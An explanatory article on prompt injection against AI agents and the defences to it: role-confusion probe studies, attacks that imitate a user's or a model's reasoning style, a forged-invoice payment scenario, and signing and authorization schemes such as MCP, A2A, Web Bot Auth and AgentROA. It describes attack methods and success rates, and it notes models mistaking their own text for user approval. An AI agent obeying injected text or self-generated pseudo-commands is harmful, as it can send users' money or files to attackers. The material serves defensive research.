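These results are much stronger evidence than a fixed test could provide, because the attacks come from a model trained to find weaknesses. However, OpenAI used the same automated approach to train Astra to resist attacks and to test it. The company measures GPT-Red's success in scenarios held back from training, which guards against memorisation but doesn't test Astra against an attacker with a different style. OpenAI also reports that as it scaled up this training, it kept finding new threats that could break existing models.

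The 99.79% is an average over single attempts. If each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure would be lower if the failures are concentrated in a few situations, but could be higher if the attacker finds one of those situations and keeps using it. An operator might accept that risk for an agent that only summarises mail. If the agent can move money, TechRepublic advises that a person should still approve every payment and that the application should check each tool call against what the authenticated user is allowed to do.

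## Do models recognise the source of a text, or guess it from the wording?

If an agent's software correctly tags a fetched email as tool output, a stranger can't change that tag, because role tags contain reserved tokens that only the software can insert. Typing the same characters into an email produces ordinary tokens. The input therefore contains the true role of every word.

A model could find the role of a piece of text by going back to the last reserved token and reading the role name next to it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a two-layer network could do this. But ordinary training doesn't force a model to learn this rule. Users usually write like users, and tools usually return text that looks like tool output, so a model that guesses the role from the wording will almost always be right. The guess fails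 when somebody disguises one kind of text as another.

### Reading a role from inside the model

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated whether models keep track of the tag or guess. As a model processes a text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a small separate program that estimates some property of the token from h. Here the property is the role r, and the probe computes

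P(role = r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

The sum runs over all the roles. Researchers fit the weights w and constants b on examples with known roles and leave the model unchanged. The probe uses only weighted sums, so it can detect a property only if the model represents it fairly directly.

Ye and colleagues trained this probe on passages of ordinary web text, putting each one inside five different tags: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's reply and tool output. The five copies had identical words, so the probe could distinguish them only by the effect of the tag on h. If it had been trained on real conversations, it could have learned that questions tend to come from users and scored well without detecting tags at all.

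The probe gives every token a score for each role. A reasoning score of 85% means the probe estimates an 85% probability that the token is inside reasoning tags. It doesn't mean that the model gets the role wrong 85% of the time.

### When the tag and the style disagree

The researchers first applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The conversation included passages of the model's reasoning, which they scored under three sets of tags.

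| Tags | Average score of the reasoning passages as reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around the whole conversation | 85% |

With the correct tags, the user's words scored 3% as reasoning and the model's replies 5%, so the probe worked on real dialogue despite being trained on web pages. With user tags around everything, the reasoning passages scored only 2% as user text. The probe was responding to style, although the researchers had built it to detect tags. They conclude that the model uses the same internal feature for text tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning.

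An injected email creates a different mismatch, because its text is inside tool tags but sounds like a user wrote it. Ye and colleagues tested this by scoring user messages from 200 real conversations in four models, first in user tags and then in tool tags.

| Model | User tags: score as user text | Tool tags: score as user text | Tool tags: score as tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
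| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tag lowered the score as user text by 3 to 12 points. If the tag had determined the role, the score would have fallen almost to zero.

Text that merely states its own source also shifts the score towards that source. The score also depends on position. The further a token is from the start of a long system message, the less it scores as system text, and inserting more system tags doesn't help. If an operator puts the rule about managers' approval at the end of a long list, it may therefore have less force than the rules at the top.

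### From scores to successful attacks

To test whether this confusion changes behaviour, the researchers built a diagnostic attack that imitates the target model's reasoning style. Models normally act on their earlier reasoning without rechecking it, so they should rarely resist text that they mistake for it. The researchers tried the attack on six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, standard attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time, while the imitation succeeded about 60% on average. It succeeded least often on the GPT-5 models, at 17–52%.

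Two variations help explain the result. Deliberately absurd arguments succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the models can't have been weighing the arguments carefully. When another model rewrote the same arguments without the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%, which is the best evidence that style causes the failure.

Ye and colleagues then tested ordinary indirect prompt injection. They hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They kept the command the same but used 212 framings that presented its source in different ways. They then grouped 1,000 attempts by how strongly the probe scored the command as user text. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest.

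The score comes from the input alone, before the model writes anything, so it can't be a side effect of the model's decision to comply. A framing might still raise both the score and the success rate for some other reason. The researchers partly address this by showing that the relationship holds among framings that claim the same source.

These results expose a weakness in the rule that tool output has no authority. Suppose the forged invoice contains a hidden line written in the user's style. The software tags it correctly as tool output, but the model represents it much like one of the user's requests. Even a model that ranks its sources perfectly would then follow the line, because it would give the line the user's rank instead of the tool's.

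This can also happen without an attacker. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), the same researchers describe a known pattern in which Claude models write text that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as one. An agent that did this could mistake its own text for the user's approval of a payment.

### Do newer models make the same mistake?

The probe results cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters with downloadable weights, because outsiders can't read the internal state of closed models. Ye and colleagues report that by June 2026 leading closed models mostly resisted the diagnostic attack. They seemed to do so by discounting reasoning that didn't sound like their own, so they were still relying on style.

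In October 2026 Edelman and colleagues reported testing newer closed models against an attack that imitates both a user's wording and the layout that separates messages. They ran the tests in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces for testing attacks on agents. Models refuse some requests whoever makes them, so the researchers compared how often a model carried out a task when the user requested it and when the request appeared in injected text.

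| Model | User asked | Injected text asked | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 obeyed the injected text about as often as it obeyed the user. In a second test, which used harmless tasks such as adding a meeting to a calendar, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). Both tests favour the attacker because the simulated tools pass on a stranger's text without filtering or altering any characters. Real email software can filter or alter that text, so these figures apply to models without that protection.

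The researchers also asked models directly whether a passage came from a tool. Misleading wording caused more errors in GPT-5.4 than misleading layout did. Layout also misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but wording hardly ever did. Models therefore rely on different cues, and style is only one of them.

Gupta and Tembey (2026) ran the closest repeat of the probe experiment in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapting role probes to Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They call their version exploratory, partly because it measures how much injected text resembles system text rather than user text. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On Qwen, AUROC was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones. On Gemma, it was 0.80 and 0.76. Both differences are in the same direction as the earlier finding,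 but the difference on Gemma is small.

### Does the true source survive inside the model?

Ye and colleagues write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. Their probes can't establish this, because the representations might still carry a trace of the tag that the probes don't detect.

Some evidence suggests that models represent more internally than they act on. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small models the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. They trained a probe on examples in which quotation marks went with one of the two uses, then tested it on examples in which they went with the other. The probe still distinguished the two uses, with an AUROC of about 0.92 in both models. A classifier that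 used only formatting, length and position did no better than chance.

However, the user's request in these prompts made the intended use clear, and none of the text was disguised. The experiment shows that a model can represent what the user wants done with a text, but not that a tool tag still works when the tagged text imitates the user.

Yu and colleagues also changed the model's internal state along the direction that separates the two uses. In the middle layers of one model, this never changed which tool the model chose, although the probe could already read the distinction there. Making the change a few layers later altered 82–98% of choices. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B. The model followed the system message over the user in only 10% of conflicts between them, even though the conflict could be read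 from its internal state. Some failures may therefore occur because the model doesn't use information it already has, and better labels alone would not fix those.

### Have models only memorised known attacks?

A model can resist an injection because it recognises that the text is tool output, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely on this resemblance, which would explain why they do well on fixed tests but badly against people who keep rewording their attacks.

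Edelman and colleagues tested a version of this claim. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist imitated wording and another to resist imitated layout. Each copy did very well on new examples of the type it had trained on, so it had not just memorised the training attacks. But training against imitated layout gave no protection against imitated wording, and the reverse gave very little. In a tiny model built for the purpose, training against imitated wording made previously unsuccessful layout attacks succeed, because the model had switched from one unreliable cue to another.

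Training on an instruction hierarchy probably makes models more likely to follow an operator's instruction over a later, conflicting one. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the text of conflicting instructions fixed and varied only how they reached 14 models. When the operator's instruction came first, Qwen 3 models followed it over the later one at most 17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 models at most 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by source, did so 63% and 76% of the time. These percentages leave out replies that followed neither instruction, and the model families differ in other ways that could also contribute to the gap.

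Even so, the tag didn't help consistently. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's instruction less often when it was in the real system message than when the same words were in a labelled user message. This may be partly because the system message also contains the tool descriptions.

The gains from OpenAI's training against GPT-Red also held up in scenarios excluded from that training, so memorisation doesn't fully explain them. But better behaviour doesn't prove that a model has learned to use the tag to identify a text's source. Despite their hierarchy training, the gpt-oss models still represented user-style text in tool tags almost entirely as user text.

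### Marking the text

If models lose track of the tag, developers can try to make the source clearer. The simplest method is to put delimiters, such as quotation marks or a line of symbols, around third-party content and tell the model not to follow instructions inside them. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) compared defences, including delimiters, on LLaMA-3-8B, a model from 2024. Delimiters reduced the attack success rate from 17.2% to 4.1% on one set of attacks, but only from 24.1% to 22.4% on another. Using a random sequence as the marker lowered the rate on most sets but raised it from 17.2% to 26.6% on one.

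A delimiter marks only the two ends of a passage. In 2024 Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting, a group of methods that includes delimiters but can also change the whole passage, for example by putting a marker between all the words or by encoding the text. Every part of the email is then marked to show its source. Developers can do this without retraining the model, but the altered text is harder to read, so a weaker model may make more mistakes with a legitimate invoice. The model still has to follow the operator's explanation of what the marker means.

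### Quarantine in a mock tool call

Since tool output has the lowest authority, a developer might present any untrusted text as the result of a tool call, even if no tool exists. Gros and Gleave expected this to help and tested it in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026). Seven models judged other models' answers, which might contain text meant to win a good grade. The judges marked answers to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect in one task, scored answers out of ten in another, and chose the better of two answers in the third.

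So that each arrangement faced similar pressure, three other models searched for attacks on it, with seven rounds of revision per search. The best attack from each search was then tried on new questions. Attacks succeeded more often with a mock tool call than with an ordinary prompt in 29 of 60 comparisons and less often in one, with no clear difference in the other 30. On the mathematics task, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 28% of the time when everything was in one user message and 60% of the time with the mock tool call. Adding a warning to the system message cut the rate to 2% without the tool call, but the rate with the tool call was 63%.

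The researchers suspect that models learn in training to treat tool results as reliable, because search results and program output usually are. Extra reasoning may help. When the researchers replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with more reasoning, the attacks' success rate with the tool call fell from 97% to 27%. Mock tool calls need no retraining and usually left the grading of honest answers about the same.

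This experiment tested judges rather than agents that read email, but agents receive email as tool output. A low rank in the hierarchy doesn't make the model less likely to accept a text's factual claims, and a false account number can do as much damage as a false instruction.

### Adding the source to every token

Other researchers encode the source in each token's embedding, the list of numbers a model first converts the token into. Wu and colleagues' instructional segment embeddings add a second learned list that depends on whether the token came from the system message, the user or outside data. Zverev and colleagues' ASIDE instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, so the same word is represented differently as data than as an instruction.

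Both methods require access to the model's weights and further training, so a business that rents a closed model can't add them. Edelman and colleagues note that segment embeddings improved resistance to injection in published tests, but that those tests didn't include attacks that imitate the message layout.

The provenance-aware transformer, which Zhang and colleagues presented in September 2026, also changes the attention mechanism, the part of the model that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The software gives each token an origin label r for the operator, the model itself, the user (or other trusted content) or an untrusted source. For a token t at position i, the model computes

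xᵢ = E[tᵢ] + α · O[rᵢ]

aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B[rᵢ, rⱼ]

In the first line, E is the ordinary embedding, O is the added origin embedding and α sets its strength. In the second, a is the attention score between positions i and j. The fraction is the usual score, which depends on the content, and B is a correction that depends only on the two origins. B is strongly negative when a token from the model or the user attends to untrusted text. For example, a correction of −5 divides an untrusted token's weight by about 148 relative to tokens with no correction.

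The researchers fine-tuned four small models, first on general tasks and then on examples of injection. On three sets of attacks from outside the training data, the success rate against LLaMA-3-8B fell from 17–24% to 0.03% or less. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same injection examples, attacks still succeeded 0.3–8.6% of the time, so most of the gain came from the training, and the new architecture removed most of what was left. An attack that made full use of the model's weights succeeded 1.4% of the time, down from 51%. LLaMA-3-8B scored 49% and Mistral-7B 43% in a comparison of general answers with those of the original model, where 50% means equal quality.

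With B switched off and the origin embeddings kept, attacks on LLaMA-3-8B succeeded 68–90% of the time, far more often than against the original model. This doesn't prove that embeddings are useless by themselves, because the model was trained with B on and had little need to learn to rely on them.

A bigger problem is that the training examples labelled only the planted instruction as untrusted and the surrounding document as trusted. Labelling a real email that way would require already knowing which sentence was the attack. In practice, software would have to mark the whole of Alice's email as untrusted, and the model would then ignore the account number along with any hidden command. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate content labelled untrusted just as strongly as it suppresses attacks, and suggest using finer labels.

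### A label the model weighs and a check it can't override

Tags, delimiters and origin embeddings become numbers that the model combines with the rest of its input, so a stranger's text can sometimes outweigh them. The correction B is finite, so a strong enough match between q and k could overcome it too. If developers made B infinitely negative, no wording could overcome it, but the model could no longer read the invoice directly.

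Edelman and colleagues suggest comparing the model's internal label for a text's source with the true source. The software knows which text came from a tool, so it can stop the agent if a probe scores part of that text as user text. Their probes, trained on conversations made of random tokens, separated clean inputs from successful imitations almost perfectly, including on attacks the probes had not seen. Asking the model to name the source was less reliable because an attacker could plant a misleading answer.

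The probe can't detect an injection that the model correctly represents as tool output but follows anyway, and running the probe requires access to the model's internal state. A program can check the payment itself without that access, by refusing any payment whose account number differs from the one on file for Alice's company. The wording of the email can't change the result, because the program compares only the account numbers.

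## Can instructions be signed, and who signs them today?

A model may misjudge who wrote a text even when the software has labelled it correctly, but a program can check a digital signature without relying on the model. If users signed their requests, the software around an agent could block any action that no signed request supports, though how hard this is depends mostly on who holds the signing keys.

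Inside one application, a single company runs both the software that signs instructions and the software that checks them, so it can create all the keys itself. Signing is still useful because a request may pass through several programs, a database and other agents before it leads to an action, and a signature lets each of them confirm that nobody has changed it. Between organisations, the receiver has to find the key of a sender it may never have dealt with, decide whether the key belongs to that sender, and decide what the sender may ask for.

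Researchers have proposed several ways to sign instructions inside one application. The main efforts between organisations authenticate things such as agents' descriptions of themselves and their visits to websites, but none of these efforts has people sign individual instructions.

### Secret words and secret tags

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) is an early proposal for signing instructions. Before the user's request reaches the main model, another model replaces each sensitive command, such as "delete", with a nonsense word that strangers don't know. The main model produces a real deletion command when it reads the nonsense word, but only an error code when it reads "delete".

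Suo tested this on deletion commands with two models, GPT-4 and a fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B. Neither model produced a deletion command in response to an unsigned order. GPT-4 carried out every signed order, while ChatGLM-6B carried out 73–100%, depending on how the order was worded. The simulated attackers used ordinary words for deletion and did not try to discover the secret word.

Despite the method's name, the nonsense word is a password, not a digital signature. It stays the same for every request, so anyone who learns it can use it. It also authenticates only the verb, so if a user asks the agent to delete whichever file an email mentions, the email's author still chooses the file.

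Later that year, *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used secret tags that change with every query. The software computes the tags with HMAC, a type of hash that depends on a secret key. One tag marks the user's request and another marks outside text. The model may respond to every instruction it finds, but it must put its answer to the user's request inside a third tag and its answers to anything else inside a fourth. The software then passes on only the text in the third tag.

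The table gives attack success rates for three kinds of planted task, such as answering an unrelated question.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, strongest standard attack | 60–98% | 61–84% |
| FATH, same attack | 0–4% | 0% |
| FATH, attack adapted to the defence | 26–34% | 0% |

In a separate test with simulated tools, even the adapted attack never succeeded against either model. But the defence lowered the average quality of ordinary answers on a ten-point scale, from 8.3 to 6.7 for Llama 3 and from 7.9 to 6.9 for GPT-3.5.

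The model chooses what goes inside the secret tag, so an attacker who can't guess the tag may still get the model to put the wrong answer there. Adapted attacks succeeded 34–56% of the time when Wang and colleagues kept the secret tags but left out the detailed instructions for labelling answers, and only 6–18% of the time when they kept the instructions but left out the tags. Most of the protection therefore came from the model following instructions, which injections are designed to disrupt. Both models are now old and the researchers wrote the adapted attacks by hand, so the results are a poor guide to how well the method would work today.

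*A2AS* (2025) proposed moving the check out of the model. The software attaches a short hash to each prompt, computed from its content, origin and other details, and validates the hash before the model reads the prompt. This can detect a prompt altered in transit, but it doesn't control what the model does after reading the prompt.

### How a signed prompt passes on its limits

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, proposed a more complete system in February 2026. It lets the model suggest whatever it likes, then checks each tool call before the tool runs. Every prompt becomes a signed record:

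P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

σ = Sign(agent's secret key, H(text, id, parent, policy, metadata))

Here H is a hash function and σ is the signature. The policy lists what the prompt allows, what it denies and any limits, such as a maximum payment. The parent is the earlier prompt that led to this one.

When a user asks an agent to pay Alice's invoice, the agent's software creates a root prompt with that request and a policy based on the user's role and the company's rules. As the agent works, it derives further prompts, such as one to search the mailbox and one to make the payment. Each derived prompt includes the text and signature of both its parent and the root.

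The signing key belongs to the agent, not the user, so the signature proves only that the agent's software recorded the request. The software still relies on an ordinary login to confirm that the user made it.

A derived prompt gets its policy by combining three others:

- Allowed = allowed by the parent ∩ allowed by the tool ∩ allowed by the company
- Denied = denied by the parent ∪ denied by the tool ∪ denied by the company
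- Limit = the strictest of the three limits

For the invoice, the calculation might look like this:

| Policy | Allowed | Denied | Payment limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request (parent) | Read mail, make payments | – | $20,000 |
| Payment tool | Make payments | – | $15,000 |
| Company | Read mail, make payments, read customer list | Send customer list outside | $10,000 |
| Derived prompt to pay Alice | Make payments | Send customer list outside | $10,000 |

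A program at the boundary of each tool enforces the result. It looks up the agent's public key in a registry, checks the signature and works out the combined policy. If any check fails, it refuses the call.

Rajagopalan and Rao prove that permissions can never grow along a chain of derived prompts. If π(P) is the set of actions that prompt P permits, then

π(Pⱼ) ⊆ π(Pᵢ) whenever Pⱼ descends from Pᵢ

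The proof is short. An intersection can remove permissions but never add one, so a resource that the root prompt denies stays out of reach however many steps the agent takes. This holds for any model and any wording of an attack. The proof doesn't show that the original policy was good, and Rajagopalan and Rao consider writing good policies the biggest remaining problem.

### A chained record of what happened

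An agent also relies on its record of earlier messages and tool results. Someone who could edit that record might insert a line stating that the user is an administrator. To detect this, Rajagopalan and Rao link the entries in a hash chain:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ, signature on the tool call, result)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an early result changes every later hash. The tool also signs its result, so an intruder can't just edit the result and recompute the chain.

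The record can also hold attestations, which are signed proofs that a particular step took place. A company could require an attestation of a manager's approval before the payment tool runs. A program checks for the attestation, so an agent that mistook its own text for an approval could not pay.

The chain protects a result only once it enters the record, so if the mail tool returns a forged invoice, the chain preserves the forgery.

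### A signed request and an unsigned invoice

Suppose the user makes a genuine request to pay the invoice that Alice has emailed, and the agent opens the forged invoice, which asks for $8,000 and names a stranger's account. If the policy says nothing about which accounts the agent may pay, these steps follow:

1. The program at the mail tool verifies the signed request to read the mailbox and allows it.
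2. The mail tool returns the forged invoice and signs it. The signature is valid, because the tool did return that text.
3. The model reads the invoice and derives a prompt to pay $8,000 to the stranger's account. The agent's software signs this prompt.
4. The program at the payment tool finds a valid signature, a complete chain back to the user's request, and an amount below the limit. It allows the payment.

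Every signature is valid, but the money still goes to a stranger because the user's signed request doesn't include an account number and the model takes one from unsigned text.

The policy would help if the forged invoice asked for the customer list instead, because the company has denied that action. But Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their system does not "verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions".

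Signing Alice's invoice wouldn't be enough either, because if the model also reads an unsigned email in the same session, that email can still influence which account the model pays. The software would have to keep unsigned text away from the model or check the account number separately.

### What Rajagopalan and Rao tested

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. The categories include planted instructions, edits to the agent's record, chains of individually harmless tool calls, and reuse of old signed requests.

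They describe a representative attack for each category but don't say how many attacks they ran, so 100% could mean six successes or six thousand. They plan to provide the full evaluation in appendices if the paper is accepted. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system builds on.

One category, "semantic drift", covers attacks that reword a forbidden request to look harmless. A signature can't detect a change of meaning, so the system uses a model to score how far a derived prompt has moved from the user's original request. Rajagopalan and Rao class this layer as advisory. The mathematical guarantees don't cover it, and the model can make mistakes.

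### Stolen keys, repeated requests and rewritten text

A thief who copies an agent's secret key can sign prompts as that agent. In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, the agent's own key signs the root prompt, so the thief could invent a user's request with a permissive policy. They write that even an agent with signing keys can't forge a parent's policy, but that holds only if someone else's key signed the parent. The program at the tool would still apply the tool's and the company's policies, which it looks up separately.

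The agent's software signs the prompts that the model derives, so an attacker may be able to get a valid signature by misleading the model, without stealing the key.

Replay means sending a genuine signed message again. A signed order to pay Alice $8,000 still passes the signature check after the payment is made, so someone with a copy could use it to trigger a second payment. To prevent this, Rajagopalan and Rao give each session a counter that goes up after every tool call. A request must contain the current number, so an old copy fails. They also check the time of each request and tie the request to one session. These measures don't stop a finance director from accidentally sending a second order, because that order is new and has its own valid signature.

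Rewriting is harder to deal with, and agents do it constantly. A signature covers an exact text, so it can't verify a model's summary or translation of that text. Suppose Alice signs a German message asking the user to pay into a new account only after she has confirmed it by telephone. A model then summarises the message in English and leaves out the condition. The signature on the German message is still valid, but the agent reads the English summary. The software could sign the summary too, but that would only prove which program produced it, not that it is accurate.

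Keeping the signed original next to the summary lets a person or another model compare them, though either could miss the omission. Exact values such as the account number are easier to preserve, because a program can copy them straight from the signed original.

### Access tokens in the Model Context Protocol

Most agents deal with systems that other companies run. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. In MCP, a client is the software on the agent's side and a server is a program that offers tools. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets permission to use a protected server over the web:

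1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find its authorization server, which issues tokens.
2. The client opens that authorization server in the user's browser, and the user approves the access.
3. The authorization server gives the client an access token for that one MCP server, often limited to certain actions, such as reading files.
4. The client includes the token in every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid and meant for it.

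The token identifies a client that may act for a user at one server, but not the text that led the agent to make a particular request. If a forged invoice misleads the agent, the payment request carries the same valid token as any other. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation also warns that requests made with a stolen token would appear legitimate to the server.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) listed six changes that strengthen authorization when they announced its July 2026 revision. One requires clients to check which authorization server sent a response, if the response names one, because a client that uses many servers could otherwise confuse them. Another ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, writes that these changes clarify established practices and introduce no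 fundamentally new concepts. The changes make tokens safer but don't add a way to sign instructions.

MCP has spread very quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so the download figure doesn't show how many servers require a token.

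Hyrax (2026), a vendor, reports that 91.5% of MCP servers lack the authorisation layer, but this is weak evidence. The same article describes authorisation as mandatory for web-based servers since November 2025, while the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification from that month makes it optional. Servers that run on the user's own computer are also supposed to get their credentials another way, so a count that included them would overstate the gap.

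### Signed agent cards in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent find another and give it a task. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Each agent has a card, a file that describes what the agent can do. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the card is normally stored at a fixed path on the agent's domain, though clients can also get it from a registry.

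Version 1.0 of A2A lets the publisher sign the card. Before signing, the publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, with fields in a fixed order and no optional spacing, so that differences in layout don't break the signature. The signature identifies a key and can include a web address where the client can fetch it.

A valid signature shows that the holder of that key signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't cover the messages the agent sends later or show that the publisher is trustworthy. A stranger can publish a card for a fake invoicing agent, sign it, and give the address of their own key, much as the owner of a lookalike domain can publish a valid DKIM key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore advises clients to decide in advance which signers they accept.

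Signing is also optional in A2A. The specification lets publishers sign their cards and recommends that clients verify any signature they find. In AG2, a software framework for building agents, developers have to turn on both signing and verification. More than 150 organisations support A2A, but that figure doesn't measure how many cards are signed.

*Agent-SD-JWT*, a February 2026 draft, criticised A2A implementations for not verifying agents' identities cryptographically and for revealing all of an agent's capabilities to anyone who looked it up. It proposed a signed card whose owner can choose which parts to disclose. This would protect the card better, but the signature would not cover instructions.

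### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth helps a website recognise the agents that visit it. The IETF working group of that name adopted the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), on September 1, 2026, according to the draft's history page (IETF, 2026). Meunier and Major work at Cloudflare and Google.

The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request to a website and includes that address. The website fetches the key from the address and checks the signature. It can recognise the same agent on later visits, even after the provider replaces its keys, because the address stays the same.

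A valid signature identifies the web address that publishes the key. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorized. The protocol doesn't authenticate human users or define how one party gives authority to another. A supplier's website can use it to identify a visiting payment agent, but the agent can't use it to check who wrote an invoice.

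The basic signature covers the website's name but not the page, the type of request or its contents. Anyone who gets a copy can attach it to a different request to the same website until it expires, and the draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. An agent can sign more, including a hash of the contents. Meunier and Major don't require this because most automated requests only fetch a page, and because an agent would have to compute the hash before sending the contents of each request.

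The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key. The provider can remove the key from its published list, but websites may keep accepting it until they refresh their saved copies. In the draft's example, websites can keep a copy for a day.

Meunier and Major mention deployments that still use an older signing format, so some agents already sign their requests, but this doesn't show how common signing is. Agents have a reason to sign if websites treat unsigned traffic worse, much as Gmail's rules gave bulk senders a reason to publish DMARC entries, but the draft lets each website decide how to treat that traffic.

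### AgentROA and other drafts

*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) proposes signing an agent's permissions. It adapts a system that internet providers use to check which network may announce a route to a block of addresses. At the start of a session, the agent receives a signed "envelope" that lists the tools it may use, identifies the exact version of the policy, and gives an expiry time.

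A program called the border gateway checks the envelope whenever the agent calls a tool. It runs outside the agent's process, so a compromised agent can't switch it off. If one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's permissions must fit within the first's, as with Rajagopalan and Rao's derived prompts.

Whoever signs the envelope controls what the agent may do. The draft's introduction assigns the signing to the organisation that authorizes the agent, but its checking procedure uses the agent's registered key. An implementer would need to resolve this discrepancy, because an agent that could sign its own envelope could grant itself permissions.

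Michalak writes that the sophistication of a prompt injection is irrelevant to the gateway's decision. This is true for a tool that the envelope doesn't list, but the gateway would still let through a payment to the wrong account unless the policy restricted which accounts the agent could pay. Before it forwards each call, the gateway creates a signed receipt containing a hash of the exact inputs. An investigator could later use the receipt to confirm which account number the agent submitted.

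The draft covers stolen keys and replay in more detail than Web Bot Auth does. It requires secure storage for secret keys, such as dedicated hardware, and recommends a registry that publishes lists of revoked envelopes. The gateway must store a record of the envelopes it has recently received and reject repeats. If it restarts and loses this record, it must refuse all envelopes from before the restart until they expire. If the gateway can't reach the registry, it may continue with saved information but must note this in its receipts.

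Michalak's draft expired in October 2026. Anyone can submit an internet draft, and one expires after six months unless its author updates it, so expiry doesn't mean the IETF considered and rejected AgentROA. But it was an individual submission that no working group had adopted, and it is not a standard. Others are still working on similar ideas. *A2A Trust* (2026), a draft from September, defines documents that let one organisation grant permissions to another's agents, and a format for audit records.

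### Who could sign an instruction from Alice?

| Effort | What it authenticates | What it identifies | Individual instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP authorisation | Access to a server | A client, usually acting for a user | No |
| Agent2Agent | An agent's card | The holder of the key that signed the card | No |
| Web Bot Auth | A request to a website | The web address that publishes the agent's keys | Only if the agent also signs the contents |
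| AgentROA | An agent's permissions | An agent's session and the tools it may use | No, but receipts include a hash of each call's inputs |

Even when a Web Bot Auth signature covers the contents of a request, it comes from the agent's provider, not the person who gave the instruction. None of the four would let the user's agent verify that Alice herself asked for a payment.

Alice could sign her own email with S/MIME or OpenPGP. The user's software would then need a reliable copy of her public key, a rule about what she may request, and a way to stop unsigned text from changing the result. Few suppliers sign their invoices this way, so the only signature the agent's software is likely to find on an invoice from Alice is the DKIM signature from her company's mail server.

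## How can software check an action against the verified source of its details?

A mail server can verify that an invoice came from supplier.example, and a signed request can show that the user wants a payment. But an agent may have read ten emails by the time it pays, and the account number could have come from any of them. To stop a payment to a stranger, the software around the model has to track which text supplied the account number and check whether the user accepts that source. The simplest approach is to show the model only mail from senders the user accepts.

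### A list of trusted senders

*Email Sender Authentication* describes a personal agent that takes requests from an iCloud mailbox. The owner keeps a file listing each trusted person's email addresses, the domains that should sign their mail, and whether that mail must pass SPF and DKIM checks. A program checks every new message against this file before the model sees it.

| Verdict | When the program gives it | What happens |
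|---|---|---|
| Verified | Listed sender, SPF and DKIM pass, expected domain signed | The agent handles the message |
| Suspicious | A check fails or another domain signed | The agent doesn't act on it, and the owner gets an alert |
| Unknown | No trustworthy authentication results | The program drops and quarantines the message |
| Untrusted | Sender not on the list | The program drops and quarantines the message |

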